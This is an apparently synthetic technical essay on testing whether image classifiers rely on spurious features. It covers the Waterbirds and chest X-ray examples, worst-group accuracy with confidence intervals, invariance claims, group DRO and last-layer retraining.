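# Worst-Group Accuracy, Altered Data and Attribution Maps as Evidence That a Model Does Not Rely on Spurious Features

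## Spurious features and what it means not to rely on one

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable connection with the label. A classifier (a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new inputs) can score well by using such a feature, then fail on data where the connection does not hold. Other names for this problem include shortcut learning, confounding and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but took its answers from the questioners' faces. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* treats these as largely one problem.

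A *cue* is the spurious feature under discussion, and the *core feature* is the part of the input that properly determines the label. A model *relies* on a cue if changing the cue without changing the core feature changes the model's output.

### Birds on pasted backgrounds, and a metal token

Much of the research on cues uses Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for the purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took bird photographs with pixel-level outlines, cut out the birds, and pasted them onto scenes from a separate collection. The bird is the core feature and the background is the cue. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbird", and all other species are labeled "landbird". The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest.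 In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. In the validation and test sets, half the birds in each class have a water background and half have a land background, so the background does not predict the label.

In the other example, from *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to find pneumonia on chest X-rays pooled from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on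 new images from the same two sources but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. It also did much worse within each source (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH), which suggests that a good part of the 0.931 came from telling the two sources apart.

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital an image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and NIH. Heat maps of that network highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient and that appears in the corner of the image. This token is the "hospital tag" of the running example. We can only infer that the pneumonia network used the token in particular, but the evidence that it used information about the hospital in some form is much stronger.

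The two cues have different origins. Real waterbirds spend more time on water, so the background would predict the label in any representative sample of photographs. The token became linked to pneumonia because two collections with very different patients were pooled. The survey calls the first kind of correlation world-induced and the second sampling-induced. It counts both as spurious, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. For someone mapping habitats, the background would be the core feature. No calculation on the data can determine whether a feature is spurious, and Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, likewise leave this to the analyst's judgement of the particular problem.

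Better models can still use such cues. In *DDxBasis*, Huang, McKay and Durr (2026) built a classifier for the same NIH collection on a recent general-purpose image encoder. They found that the classifier used the film's view position, roughly the direction in which the beam passed through the chest.

### Why ordinary training picks up cues

Ordinary training, known as empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model's parameters to minimise its average error over the training set. This objective does not distinguish a bird from the water behind it, and using both can reduce the error. In the Waterbirds training set, a water background is 19 times as common behind a waterbird as behind a landbird (95% against 5%). If the background carries no further information about the individual bird, the best possible predictor multiplies the odds of "waterbird" by 19 when the scene is water and divides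 them by 19 when it is land. A clear view of a pelican outweighs that factor, but when the bird is only a blurred brown shape, the background decides the prediction. A model that ignored the background would therefore do worse on average on images from the same source as the training set.

There is also a pull towards whatever is simple. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as if it were the shortest available description of its training labels. Leaving out a term that is the same for every model, the expected length of that description is

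L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of bits per label that p wastes compared with the true distribution. With little data the first term dominates and a crude rule wins. Suppose, with invented figures, that "water means waterbird" takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.2 bits per image, while a rule that recognises the birds takes 10,100 bits and wastes none. The better rule pays for itself only after 50,000 images.

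More data of the same kind helps only within limits, because it can first drive out a simple cue and later bring in a complicated one. As N grows without bound, the same formula selects the model with the least waste, however complicated, and if a cue carries information that the core feature lacks, that model uses the cue as well. Marty and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits with coloured ink and small watermarks as cues, and the networks moved from one feature to another as the theory predicts.

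*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses the training process in a case simple enough for proof. The label depends on whether two input coordinates agree (the core feature), which no linear rule can capture. A third coordinate, the cue, matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. A small two-layer network learns the cue first, exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority of examples by a wide margin, those examples produce little error to learn from, and the weight on the core feature stays small. As the number of input dimensions grows, accuracy tends to 1 where the cue agrees with the label and to 0 where it disagrees, even with about as much data as would be enough to learn the core feature without the cue. The proof applies only when λ shrinks towards zero as the dimension grows. For a fixed λ,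 preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns the core feature too, without forgetting the cue.

Photographs seem closer to this milder case. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its accuracy was 73.8% on the kind of image where it did worst, and the corresponding figure was 93.7% when they showed it the same birds on plain grey. The network could recognise the birds well, but it gave the background too much weight when there was one.

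For the X-rays, Zech and colleagues isolated the cause with an experiment. They drew training sets of 10,000 patients each from Mount Sinai and the NIH, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two sources. With an even division, the network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same sources and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 0.1% of the NIH patients had pneumonia, so that the hospital helped predict the disease, the network's score rose to 0.899 on the same sources but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

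Average accuracy hides a model's reliance on a spurious feature because the usual test set has the same correlation as the training set. A model that used only the background would score 95% on images composed like the Waterbirds training set, but it would misclassify every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3%, with each kind of image weighted by its share of the training set, but they scored 60.0% on the kind where they did worst.

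### Groups, and three kinds of evidence

The 60.0% comes from sorting the test images before scoring them. A *group* is all examples that share a label and a value of the cue. Waterbirds has four: waterbirds on water, waterbirds on land, landbirds on water and landbirds on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the accuracies measured separately on each group:

worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of P(f(x) = y | (x, y) belongs to g),

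where f(x) is the label that the model assigns to the input x and y is the correct one. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, define the same quantity from the other side, as the largest error rate in any group. For a heavily unbalanced disease, where accuracy means little, researchers sometimes report the worst-group AUC instead, as Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, do for chest X-rays.

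*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) applies the definition beyond images, to agents trained by reinforcement learning to choose between a web search and a code interpreter. In training, factual questions called for a search and came with a pair of answer tags, while mathematical questions called for code. When the experimenters appended the tags to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. The paper measures reliance on the cue by the difference between worst-group and average error. This is a natural measure, but an example below shows that it can mislead.

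Developers can offer three main kinds of evidence that a model does not rely on a cue. They can report worst-group accuracy, which measures how often the model is right when the cue suggests the wrong label. They can alter the cue in the data, either to test whether a trained model's output changes or to train a model on data where the cue no longer predicts the label. Or they can produce attribution maps, which score each part of an input for its contribution to the output, so that a reviewer can check whether the high scores are on the bird or on the lake.

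### Four claims that pass for one

These kinds of evidence bear on different claims, though people use the same sentence for all of them. "The model does not rely on the background" may mean:

- *No encoding*: the model's internal representation of an image holds no information about the background.
- *Invariance*: the model's output does not change when the background changes.
- *Equal accuracy*: the model is right equally often in every group.
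- *An accuracy floor*: the model's accuracy in every group exceeds some threshold, say 90%.

Invariance is the one that matches the definition of reliance, and Veitch and colleagues give it an exact form. Let X be the input and Z the cue, and let X(z) be the input that would have arisen had the cue taken the value z with all else left as it was. They call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z when, for every pair of cue values z and z′,

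f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)),

apart from exceptions whose total probability is zero. For Waterbirds the condition says that the same bird in the same pose must produce the same output on a lake and in a forest.

With most data this can't be checked directly, because each photograph has only one background. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences that can be tested on ordinary data. When the label and the cue both affect the input, as species and background both affect a photograph, an invariant predictor's output must be statistically independent of the cue among examples with the same label. This condition is necessary but not sufficient. A water background could raise the scores of half the waterbirds and lower those of the other half in a way that leaves the distribution of scores the same as on land, even though every score changed. Other causal structures require a different independence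 condition, and a tester who picks the wrong one may discard information or fail to encourage invariance.

Equal accuracy can hold without invariance, and so can an accuracy floor. Take a model that computes

score = 3 × core + 1 × cue,

where core is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, cue is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a positive score means "waterbird". The four groups get scores of 4, 2, −2 and −4:

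| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Landbird | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 − 1 = −4 |

The model labels every example correctly, so worst-group accuracy is 100% and the accuracy gap between groups is zero, yet changing the background moves every score by 2. Using the gap to measure reliance would therefore show no reliance on the background. If the score is a log-odds, as in many classifiers, changing the background from lake to forest lowers the model's probability of "waterbird" from 98% to 88%. Adding separate scores for bird and background is also a plausible model of what real networks do. Kirichenko and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, a network's scores are close to the score for the bird alone plus the score for the background alone.

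Reliance on the background matters even if people act only on labels and never on scores. The background doesn't change the label for any of these four inputs, but it can when the core feature is weaker. If half the waterbird is behind a reed and its core value falls from 1 to 0.3, the score is 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 on water and 0.9 − 1 = −0.1 on land, so the background now decides the label. The test set contained no half-hidden birds, so testing did not reveal this.

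Conversely, a model can ignore the background and still be less accurate in one group. Suppose the photographs were real, and photographers happened to stand further away from waterbirds on land. A model that used only the bird might score 97% in three groups and 85% in that one, because the birds are small and hard to see. Moving any of those birds to a lake, at the same size, would not change the output, so the gap is not evidence that the model relies on the background, though users have good reason to care about it. The case is less clear if a brown bird is hard to see because the background is also brown. Changing the background then changes the output, so by the strict definition the model fails invariance, even though it does not use the forest itself to predict the class. The tester has to decide beforehand whether camouflage counts as a change in the cue or in the visible core feature.

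Low worst-group accuracy is weak evidence on its own that a network relies on a spurious feature. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only on images of birds against plain grey, so it could not learn from those images which backgrounds go with which birds. Its worst-group accuracy on the normal Waterbirds test was 75.2%, hardly better than the 73.8% of the network trained on images with correlated backgrounds. Presumably the network did poorly because it had not seen birds against real backgrounds in this training, although its earlier training on general photographs may also have left it with some associations between birds and backgrounds.

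The claim that a network does not encode a characteristic is stronger than most people need, because a network may encode information without using it. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, say it is unclear how to establish whether a model uses a characteristic that it encodes. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure the difference between encoding and use. They took six networks' internal representations of X-rays, subtracted the part that a linear regression could predict from a given patient characteristic, retrained the final classifier, and measured how much its AUC fell. A linear classifier could recover the patient's sex from the representations with an AUC of 0.942, but removing sex lowered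 the final classifier's AUC by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to recover (0.774), but removing it lowered the AUC by 0.018, the largest drop for any characteristic they tried.

The same study is relevant to equal accuracy because AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, while removing race lowered AUC by only 0.0015 on average. Removing race together with related heart conditions did not narrow the differences between groups, which corresponded to differences in how common each finding was. These results apply only to linear use of the information, because a small neural network could still recover sex with an AUC of 0.97 after the subtraction. The experimenters also retrained the classifier each time, so they measured how well a classifier could do without the information, not exactly how the original classifier used it.

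A tester checking whether a network encodes a spurious cue can also mistake the core feature for the cue. In the Waterbirds training set, the type of bird predicts the background 95% of the time. A probe (a small classifier that predicts the background from the network's internal representation) will therefore succeed even if the network has discarded everything in the background. The tester has to run the probe on data where bird and background are unrelated.

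The accuracy floor is the weakest claim about mechanism, but it is often the one that matters most to a user. A useless model can easily be invariant. One that labels every image "landbird" is perfectly invariant to the background and encodes nothing, but it is wrong about every waterbird. The table compares the cases, with 90% as the floor.

| Model | No encoding | Invariance | Equal accuracy | Floor of 90% |
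|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score = 3 × core + 1 × cue | No | No for the score, yes for the label | Yes, 100% everywhere | Yes |
| Looks only at the bird; distant birds in one group | Yes | Yes | No, 97% and 85% | No |
| Always right about the bird; stores the background and never uses it | No | Yes | Yes, 100% everywhere | Yes |
| Answers "landbird" every time | Yes | Yes | No, 100% and 0% | No |

### Writing the claim down

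The claim that a model does not rely on a spurious feature can mean many things, so a developer should state it in full before collecting evidence. The developer should specify the feature, the range of values over which it may vary, the deployment conditions and the tolerance.

Naming the cue takes care, because "the model does not rely on the metal token" and "the model does not rely on the hospital" are different claims. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Painting over the token would therefore leave the hospital identifiable from most of the rest of the image, and a model could pass a test on the token while using the hospital as much as before.

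The range of values matters because a model may still classify correctly when a cue changes slightly but fail when it changes a lot. In the 3-to-1 model, the cue took only the values +1 and −1. A background with a value of −4 would give a waterbird a score of 3 − 4 = −1 and the wrong label. Waterbirds covers ocean, natural lakes and two kinds of forest, so a result on those scenes does not by itself extend to beaches, snow or a zoo enclosure.

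The changes a model encounters depend on where and how it is deployed. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under stated assumptions, the invariant predictor that is best on the training data remains the best invariant predictor when only the spurious association shifts and the share of each label stays the same. That guarantee does not cover a new type of scanner that alters how lungs look. Testing at other hospitals may not be enough either. Zech and colleagues point to pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a chest tube. A model that detects tubes could do well at many hospitals, because the treatment is similar everywhere, but miss untreated patients who arrive in an emergency department.

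The claim also needs a tolerance, because counterfactual invariance requires exact equality, which a trained network will hardly ever achieve. The developer should set the tolerance before seeing any results and state whether it applies to the score, the probability or the final label. For the birds, a testable claim might be that for at least 99% of birds of the species in the test set, at the same size and resolution, exchanging an ocean or lake background for a bamboo or broadleaf forest, or the reverse, changes the predicted probability of "waterbird" by no more than 0.05. The 3-to-1 model has perfect worst-group accuracy but exceeds this tolerance on every waterbird, where the probability changes by 0.10.

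## Measuring worst-group accuracy

Most of the decisions in measuring worst-group accuracy come before the tester runs the model:

1. Choose the cues and list the values each one can take.
2. Cross the cues with the labels, so that every combination is a group.
3. Record the cue values of every test example, preferably without seeing the model's outputs.
4. Set a minimum group size for a verdict.
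5. Run the model on examples that nobody used for training it or for choosing between models, and compute each group's accuracy with an interval.
6. Report every group, with its size and the number of correct answers, including groups too small for a verdict.

### Forming the groups

Even a large test set may contain a very small group. The table gives the counts for Waterbirds and for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which the label is usually blond hair and the cue is gender. *SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) list the same figures.

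| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| Woman, not blond | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Man, not blond | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Woman, blond | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Man, blond | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

CelebA has 19,962 test images, but if the model does worst on blond men, its worst-group accuracy depends on 180 of them.

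Each additional cue multiplies the number of groups by the number of values it can take. *ExMap* (Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer, 2024) uses UrbanCars, among other data sets. UrbanCars has two labels (urban or country car) and two cues (the background and a nearby object, each urban or country), which makes eight groups. With the same two labels, ten two-valued cues would make 2,048. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from six demographic attributes, before crossing them with the label. The groups soon become tiny. In one experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), crossing four attributes split 4,522 training records into 228 groups of about 20, each with about five positive examples.

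One way to limit the number of groups is to cross each cue with the label but not with the other cues. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a benchmark with 16 overlapping groups based on eight identities, such as female, black and Muslim. Crossing all eight identities with each other and the label would give 512 groups. However, leaving the cues uncrossed can hide a failure on a combination of them. For example, an image of an urban car with a country background and a country object nearby, where both cues suggest the wrong label, would fall into two larger groups that also contain easier images. The *meval* toolbox for testing medical-image models (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) lets the user choose how many attributes to cross and the minimum group size.

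A tester can also merge similar cue values, but should make that decision before seeing any results. Suppose a model gets 12 of 20 waterbirds right on beaches and 171 of 180 right in forests. Merging the two backgrounds gives an accuracy of 91.5% and hides the 60% accuracy on beaches.

Some groups may have no test examples. In MetaShift, whose counts *SAGE* also gives, the training photographs show cats on beds and sofas and dogs with benches and bikes, while all the test photographs show shelves. The test measures accuracy on 201 cats and 259 dogs in a new setting, but not on dogs on sofas, where the training correlation would mislead the model most directly. The report should list that group as unmeasured.

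The best remedy for a small or empty group is to collect more examples of it. When that is impossible, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, propose training a generative model on the whole test set and using it to produce more examples of the small group. In their experiments, mainly on tabular data, the generated examples gave better estimates of accuracy in small groups than the few real examples did. But the generator must infer what the group looks like partly from other groups, and it may get wrong what makes the group difficult. Accuracy on generated examples is therefore an estimate to report beside the number of real examples, and a poor reason for passing a group that has hardly any real ones.

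### Putting an interval on each group

A group's measured accuracy would change somewhat if the tester drew different examples. A 95% confidence interval allows for this: over many repeated test sets, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true accuracy. For a group of n examples of which the model gets a proportion p right, the Wilson interval, as written out in *ReplayAudit* (2026), is

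[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If a model is 90% accurate on CelebA's 180 blond men, the 95% Wilson confidence interval runs from 84.7% to 93.6%. For the same accuracy on 642 waterbirds, it runs from 87.4% to 92.1%. Two methods whose worst-group accuracies on CelebA differ by a point or two may therefore be equally good.

The more familiar Wald interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), fails in small groups. If a model gets 10 out of 10 right, the Wald interval has zero width, as if the true accuracy were certainly 100%, while the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%.

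André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, tested how often common confidence intervals contain the true value. They fitted distributions to the outputs of 19 models on each of 12 medical classification tasks, treated those distributions as the truth, and repeatedly drew samples from them. With 10 examples, the Wilson interval for accuracy contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The figure was 91% for the percentile bootstrap, which resamples the test examples and takes the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies, and 88% for a corrected version of it. These differences mattered only below about 25 examples. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval tended to be too wide. Small samples were uninformative even when coverage was good, because intervals from 10 examples were typically about 50 percentage points wide. Narrowing the interval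 to 10 points took about 250 examples.

The Wald interval also performed poorly in other simulations, though they measured different quantities. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), which tested software agents three times on each task, the Wald interval contained the true success rate only 25% of the time, while the Wilson interval did so about 95% of the time. In *CleanScore* (2026), the Wald interval's worst coverage was 91%, in an audit of 50 items where few items showed any difference. *CleanScore* relies on a more conservative interval below 200 items. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues studied gaps between groups in the rate of favourable decisions. For a group of two people, the Wald and bootstrap intervals were both absurdly narrow, running from −0.204 to −0.192, while a Bayesian interval ran from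 −0.190 to 0.488. They recommend the Bayesian interval whenever any count in the comparison is below 30.

All these formulas assume independent test examples. Ten X-rays of one patient carry less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients, so the tester should keep one image per patient, as Sutariya and Petersen did in their chest X-ray example, or resample whole patients in a bootstrap. Ignoring such structure can make intervals much less reliable. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, intervals for a suite of tasks had 17% coverage when they accounted only for variation between repeated runs, and 95% when they also accounted for the choice of scenarios and configurations.

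Many papers report a different measure of spread, the standard deviation over several training runs. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2024), for example, reports 84.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6 over three runs for one method on CelebA, using a summary score based on worst-group accuracy. The 0.6 measures how much the score varies when someone retrains the model and tests it on the same images. It doesn't include variation from the choice of images, which alone gives an accuracy of 84% on 180 images a standard error of 2.7 points.

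### Passed, failed or unresolved

Suppose the claim is that accuracy exceeds 90% in every group. A group passes if the whole interval for its accuracy lies above 90%, and fails if the whole interval lies below. Otherwise the result for that group is unresolved.

| Group size | Passes with | Unresolved with | Fails with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 170 or more right | 155 to 169 right | 154 or fewer right |
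| 642 | 593 or more right | 563 to 592 right | 562 or fewer right |

A group with fewer than 35 examples cannot pass, because even a perfect score leaves the lower end of the Wilson interval below 90%. This gives a principled minimum group size for the 90% floor. Ferrara and colleagues call the corresponding range in their own test the "no-power" zone. Groups below the minimum still belong in the report because they can fail. For example, 10 correct out of 20 gives an interval of 30% to 70%, which is ample evidence of a problem.

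Calling small groups unresolved puts the burden of proof on the developer. Himmelreich and colleagues contrast an "optimist", who accepts a model unless the data show that some group is below the floor, with a "pessimist", who rejects it unless the data show that every group is above. The optimist would accept that a group meets a 90% floor even if the model got only eight of ten examples right. The optimist's rule can also reward a developer for having little data, since collecting more might expose a failure. The pessimist's rule is therefore better for evidence that a developer offers in support of a model. The entry for a small group might read "waterbirds in zoo enclosures: 11 of 12 right, interval 65% to 99%, unresolved". The developer has not established the claim for every group while any such entry remains.

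Unresolved groups will be common. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (Adu Bonsu, 2026) compared two models that predict deaths in intensive care, using a test set of about 50,000 admissions. The data were sufficient to detect a meaningful difference in AUC in 75% of the groups defined by one attribute, 31% of those defined by two and none of those defined by three. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) also treats "inconclusive" as a separate verdict, and *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* warns that a real disparity in a small group can remain uncertified.

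Showing that a model has a lower error rate requires more examples. If the true error rate is 1%, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent examples is 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. A developer who wants to claim an error rate under 1% with 95% confidence therefore needs about 300 examples without an error. With one error, the requirement rises to 473 examples, and with two, to 628. When there are no errors in n examples, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n. If a model classified all 180 of CelebA's blond men correctly, its developer could claim only that the error rate for that group is below about 1.7%. For a group of 642 waterbirds, the developer could claim an error rate under 1% only if the model made at most two mistakes.

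### Two biases in the headline number

The lowest of several noisy accuracy estimates tends to be below the true worst-group accuracy. Suppose a model is truly 90% accurate in each of eight groups of 180 examples. Each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/180), or 2.24 points. The smallest of eight independent normal values is on average 1.42 standard errors below the mean, so the expected worst-group accuracy is 90 − 1.42 × 2.24, or about 87%. The measured gap between average and worst-group accuracy would be about three points, even though the true gap is zero. For Waterbirds, which has fewer and larger groups, the same calculation gives a bias of about one point. The bias is greatest when the groups' true accuracies are nearly equal, and it almost vanishes when one group's accuracy is far below the rest.

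For the same reason, it is hard to identify the worst group reliably when several groups have similar accuracy. Adu Bonsu ranked 158 groups of patients by an index of model disagreement and severity on one part of the data, and by the AUC difference alone on another part. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.03.

Choosing the best of many models by worst-group accuracy biases the chosen model's score upwards. Suppose a developer trains 20 models, each truly 90% accurate on blond men, and keeps the one that scores highest on the 182 blond men in CelebA's validation set. If the models' errors are independent, the chosen model will score about 94% on average. In practice, models tend to fail on the same difficult images, which makes the bias smaller. Trying more models makes it larger. A new test set removes the bias, provided the developer uses that set once and does not go back to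 choose another model.

The two biases can partly cancel. If the developer instead chose among the 20 models by their minimum over eight groups of 180, the selected model would score about 89%, close to the true 90%. The scores are this close only because of the numbers in this example, and with 200 models the selected model's score would be higher. It is safer to remove the selection bias with new test data and then judge each group by its own interval.

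### Testing many groups at once

If eight groups are each tested at the 5% level, a model whose accuracy exactly equals the floor in every group has a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false alarm. Whether the tester should correct for this depends on the claim.

Someone who wants to identify the groups in which a model fails should correct for multiple comparisons. Sutariya and Petersen's toolbox uses the Holm–Bonferroni method. For eight groups, this method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in turn with 0.05/8, 0.05/7 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. A tester who wants all eight confidence intervals to contain the true accuracies at once 95% of the time can use z = 2.73 instead of 1.96. For a group of 180 examples with 90% accuracy, this widens the interval from ±4.4 to ±6.1 percentage points. For overlapping groups, Adu Bonsu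 uses a bootstrap that resamples patients, which preserves the dependence between the groups.

A developer who claims that every group exceeds the floor needs no correction. If the claim is false, at least one group is below the floor, and the developer can succeed only if that group wrongly passes its own test, which happens at most about 5% of the time. But the claim is harder to establish because every group must pass. Under the rule in the table above, a model that is truly 94% accurate in each of eight groups of 180 has about a 0.3% chance of passing the 90% floor in all of them. At 97% accuracy, the chance is 85%.

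Corrections do not make an unreliable test reliable. In one of Adu Bonsu's simulations, with 25 patients in the group and no true difference between the models, the procedure found a difference 61% of the time, while its large-sample formula predicted 29%. The observed and predicted rates were close only when there were about 200 patients or more.

The choice of comparison group can also hide a model's reliance on a spurious feature. To limit the number of tests, Sutariya and Petersen compare each group with its complement, which differs in every attribute, so women under 25 are compared with people who are neither women nor under 25. If the attributes were bird label and background, waterbirds on land would be compared with landbirds on water. The background is misleading in both groups, so a model that relied on it could do equally badly on both and show no difference. A tester can avoid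 this by comparing waterbirds on land with waterbirds on water, or by comparing each group's accuracy with a fixed minimum.

The choice of metric can also change the result. In one chest X-ray example, the rate at which the model wrongly labeled patients with a finding as "no finding" differed significantly between racial groups, but AUC did not. Unlike AUC, accuracy depends on the threshold used to turn a score into a diagnosis, so the tester should set that threshold before the test. AUC can be computed only for groups that contain both positive and negative examples, so the groups must be defined by the cue alone rather than by the cue and the label.

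### Wrong cue labels

None of these intervals accounts for examples assigned to the wrong group. Even a low rate of labeling errors in a large group can substantially change the measured accuracy of a small one. Chakraborty and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% for an ordinarily trained network on CelebA. Suppose that this is the true figure for the 180 blond men, that the network classifies 95% of the 2,480 blond women correctly, and that the gender label is wrong for 2% of each group. About 50 women then join the men's group and about four men leave it. The group now has 226 members, more than a fifth of them women, and its measured accuracy is about 53%. The labeling errors have raised measured accuracy by about 12 points, and a larger test set with the same error rate would overstate it by just as much.

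Random mistakes in the cue labels usually make the worst group's accuracy look better, because they add examples that the model handles well. The tester can have a second person check the labels without seeing the model's outputs. Checking all 180 images in the small group takes little time and finds the women who were wrongly included. To find the men who were wrongly left out, the tester also has to check the larger group or a random sample from it.

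## What a high worst-group score shows

A model may still rely on the cue even if the developer has enough examples of every group to establish that its accuracy exceeds 90% in all of them, as the 3-to-1 example showed. How strongly a high score counts as evidence against reliance depends partly on how the developer achieved it. The two standard ways to raise the score are to train the whole network to improve accuracy on its worst group and to retrain only the last layer on balanced data.

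### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, replaces the average loss of ordinary training with the loss of the worst group. The loss is a smooth measure of error, which grows as the model assigns less probability to the correct label. Group DRO looks for the parameters θ that minimise

max over groups g of (average loss on the training examples in g).

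It needs a group label for every training example. The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a group g at random, and an example from that group.
2. Multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1.
4. Move the parameters against the gradient of the loss, by an amount proportional to q_g.

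Suppose four groups start with equal weights, η is 0.5, and the loss is 2.0 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for each other group. If the losses stay the same while the algorithm draws once from each group, the weight of waterbirds on land rises from 0.25 to 0.46, and each of the other weights falls to 0.18.

Group DRO fails when a network can fit its training set perfectly, because every group's loss is then close to zero. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO networks reached 100% accuracy in every training group, but only 76.9% in the worst test group on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. The CelebA figure was no better than for ordinary training. Strong penalties on large parameters, or stopping training early, prevented the perfect fit. With a strong penalty, group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6%, against 21.3% for ordinary training with the same penalty.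 After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% and ordinary training 63.7%.

The objective does not require the model to ignore the background. Suppose photographers stood further away from birds outside their usual setting. The score from the bird alone might then be +3 for waterbirds on water and −3 for landbirds on land, but only +1 for waterbirds on land and −1 for landbirds on water. A model that used only the bird would have its largest loss in the two groups with unusual backgrounds. It could reduce that loss by adding 1 to the score for a land background and subtracting 1 for water, which treats land as a sign of a waterbird. The scores would become 2, −2, 2 and −2, with equal losses in all four groups, but swapping the background behind any bird would still change its score by 2.

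A score can also rise because the model gets better at recognising the core feature. In an analysis of normally distributed features, *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) splits the worst-group error into a term for the cue and a term for the core feature. Strengthening the core-feature term lowers the error even if the cue term stays the same.

### Retraining the last layer

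Most neural classifiers consist of a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a last layer, which adds those numbers up with different weights. Last-layer retraining, which Kirichenko and colleagues call deep feature reweighting, changes only the last layer's weights. The developer trains the whole network normally, discards the last layer, and runs the extractor on held-out data with the same number of examples from each group. The developer then fits a logistic regression to the extractor's outputs and uses it as the new last layer. The Waterbirds validation set has enough images for 133 per group, or 532 in all.

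Izmailov and colleagues used this procedure to test whether group DRO produces better features or only a better last layer, and found that it mainly changed how the network weighted its features. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for an ordinarily trained network and 90.6% for a group DRO network. After they retrained the last layer of each, it was 91.1% and 90.0%. Across all six of their data sets, no robust training method improved on the features from ordinary training by more than one or two points once the last layers had been retrained.

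Izmailov and colleagues got their best results, 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA, by training a larger network, ConvNext, in the ordinary way and then fitting a new last layer. The Waterbirds images contributed very little to the features. A ConvNext pretrained on general photographs, whose classes included many of the same birds, reached 94.0% on Waterbirds with only a new last layer, and training the feature extractor on Waterbirds as well raised this only to 94.3%. The features still contained the background. When the researchers fitted a last layer to predict the background instead of the bird, a smaller network trained in the ordinary way was right about 91% of the time in its worst group. A high worst-group score is therefore no evidence that a model doesn't encode the spurious feature.

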